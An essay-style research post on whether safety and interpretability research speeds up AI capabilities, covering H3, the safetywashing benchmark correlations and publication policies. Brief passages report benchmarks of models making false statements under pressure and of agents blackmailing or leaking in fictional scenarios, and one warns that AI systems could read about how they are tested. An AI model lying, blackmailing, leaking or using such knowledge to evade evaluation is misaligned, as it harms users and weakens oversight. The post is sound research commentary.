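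Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks that Olsson's group had linked to learning from prompts. In one, the model had to recall the symbol that had followed a special marker, and in the other, the value that went with a given key. Two older state space designs scored 36% and 7% on the marker task, while attention scored 100%. Fu's group then designed H3 to remember and compare symbols, and it also scored 100% on that task.

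The next table shows how well larger models predicted ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A hybrid keeps two attention layers and replaces the rest.

| Model | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Older design (Gated State Spaces) | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Attention only | 20.6 |
| Older design, hybrid | 19.8 |
| H3, hybrid | 19.6 |

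Without attention layers, H3 was much better than the older design. In the hybrids, which Fu and colleagues went on to scale up, its advantage shrank to 0.2, probably because the two attention layers already provided the recall that the older design lacked. So the borrowed tests led to a large improvement in models without attention but contributed little to the hybrids, which performed best.

Fu and colleagues also took only a diagnosis from interpretability. The parts of H3 came from earlier work on state space models and on a form of attention that needs less compute. The key-and-value task also predated Olsson's paper. Without that paper, they might still have noticed that their models were poor at recall.

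One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* wrote that no advance inspired by interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. That claim is harder to defend now. Mamba, a widely used design from late 2023, builds partly on H3. Albert Gu developed it with Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and they tested it, like H3, on an induction task. AI21's Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0 combine Mamba layers with attention. These are commercial models, though not the most capable ones, and the interpretability finding was a small part of what went into them.

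*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, claims that studies of attention have brought a larger benefit. It cites research on attention sinks, which are words, often the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, include a learned version of this effect. But researchers trying to make models handle long texts did much of the research on attention sinks, so it is better evidence that understanding models can improve them than that alignment research sped up capabilities.

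Interpretability has also had a limited effect on alignment. A critic of open publication could name only one new alignment method that came from interpretability. The method steers a model by adding to its internal activity. Another commenter replied with a second, similar one. Dismissing H3 as unimportant while counting every modest alignment result as a success would be inconsistent.

### Do safety scores just track capability?

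Safety research can also help capabilities when researchers measure safety in a way that rewards general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this was in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighting the results so that a single score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

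| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Knows everyday ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resists jailbreaks (three types) | −28 to −43% |
| Isn't sycophantic | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −81 to −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

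The choice of metric can matter as much as the research topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If model A is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and model B is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But A's Brier score is 0.09 and B's is 0.24, where lower is better, because A is right more often. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

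These correlations don't show that a safety method makes a particular model more capable. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after using the method to find that out. The companies with the most computing power also tend to employ many safety researchers, so their models may do better partly because of safety work. A problem that improves with scale can still be serious in the meantime. The results do show that a paper reporting a higher TruthfulQA score may be describing ordinary capability research.

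The study used models from 2024 or earlier, but later work mostly supports separating a model's knowledge from its behavior. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) pressured models to make false statements, then used neutral questions about the same facts to determine their beliefs. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and avoiding dangerous actions.

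The results still depend on the measure and the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent acted unsafely. The correlation between scores and general knowledge was 0.71 when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. When only recognition of safe behaviour counted, the correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models tested, but 0.16 across 20. More capable models also tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models.

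*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that it took three factors to describe the results, so a single safety score leaves out a lot. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. More capable models evidently don't automatically become safer in every way, which leaves plenty of alignment work that need not increase capabilities.

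### Policies on what to publish

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted the best-known policy of withholding research. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems, and it worried that success would also show others how to build them. It also wanted its researchers to be able to pursue ideas without first worrying about whether they would be safe to share.

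MIRI's secrecy meant that outsiders could not build on the work or find mistakes in it. By the end of 2020, MIRI had said that this research was progressing more slowly than it had hoped, and in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, and it may have been unrelated to the slow progress.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case, comparing how much a finding would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities, and choosing the audience accordingly. Researchers could send a risky result to a few trusted people, post a less risky one on an alignment forum, and put a safe one online as a preprint or submit it to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest to share. Methods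 for detecting what a model represents seemed safer, and another example of a known mechanism safer still. They advised caution by default because nobody can unpublish a result, but told beginners not to worry much about their first projects.

Several researchers responded in the same post. Neel Nanda thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish, since work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a large interpretability community that shared freely among its members but not with the rest of the world. This would preserve some spillovers, but nobody had set up the vetting and agreements it would need. Another supporter of private sharing was asked how it would work and could suggest little beyond keeping results within one research group.

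Companies' stated policies mostly treat safety and capability research separately. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less but make sharing safety research more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress, and it has published a great deal of interpretability research. Separating the two is a sensible default, but it gives little guidance on methods like RLHF, which belong in both categories. Companies can also make the same publishing decisions to protect commercial secrets.

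Some groups withhold only the part of their work that would lose its value if everyone had it. The MASK benchmark has 1,000 public questions and 500 private ones for checking whether developers have trained models on the public set. METR also keeps many of its test tasks private. Other researchers lose little, because they can still read how the tests work and use the public examples.

### When would withholding help?

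Withholding a result can improve safety's position relative to capabilities only if it slows capability groups more than safety groups and nobody else would soon find the result. Suppose publication would save capability groups three months and safety groups one. Withholding the result would then improve safety's relative position by two months, but if someone else will publish it in two weeks, the benefit is at most about two weeks.

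These conditions are hard to meet together. If nobody else is likely to find a result for years, that includes other safety groups, so they lose more from the secrecy. Private sharing reduces that loss for groups with the right contacts, but not for a doctoral student or an academic outside the network. Each person who learns the secret also makes a leak more likely.

One harmless published result is Google DeepMind's finding that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model also works on the chatbot made from it. A forum post by Connor Kissane and colleagues had reported much the same for other models a month earlier, and anyone with the base model and the chatbot could have checked it in days. Companies could do little with the finding to make a model more capable, but OpenAI's researchers relied on it in their study of misaligned personas. Withholding it would therefore have met neither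 condition.

Induction heads are a harder case, because Fu and colleagues did use them. But researchers were already under pressure to make state space models better at recall, and knowing about induction heads saved H3's designers at most some of the work of diagnosing the problem. Interpretability researchers have also used induction heads as a standard example for years. I think Anthropic was right to publish, although a few harmless releases don't prove that the next one will be. Hobbhahn and Chan expected a small number of findings to have most of the impact, good or bad.

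Secrecy particularly hinders the development of tools. In a comment quoted under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, the LessWrong user 1a3orn pointed out that software gets better when thousands of people use it, complain and fix small things. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner within five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. The value of that trade depends on whether people would use the tools to find dangerous behaviour or mainly to improve products.

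Automated research could strengthen or weaken the case for withholding results. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that future AI systems might read publications about how researchers test them, which is a reason to keep some test details private. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers relied heavily on published methods, and agents working on capabilities could presumably do the same, so a harmful idea might spread faster. But agents could also rediscover a withheld idea sooner, so keeping it private would gain less time. The case for withholding would be strongest for a result that agents could quickly use to build a more capable model but would be unlikely to find by themselves.
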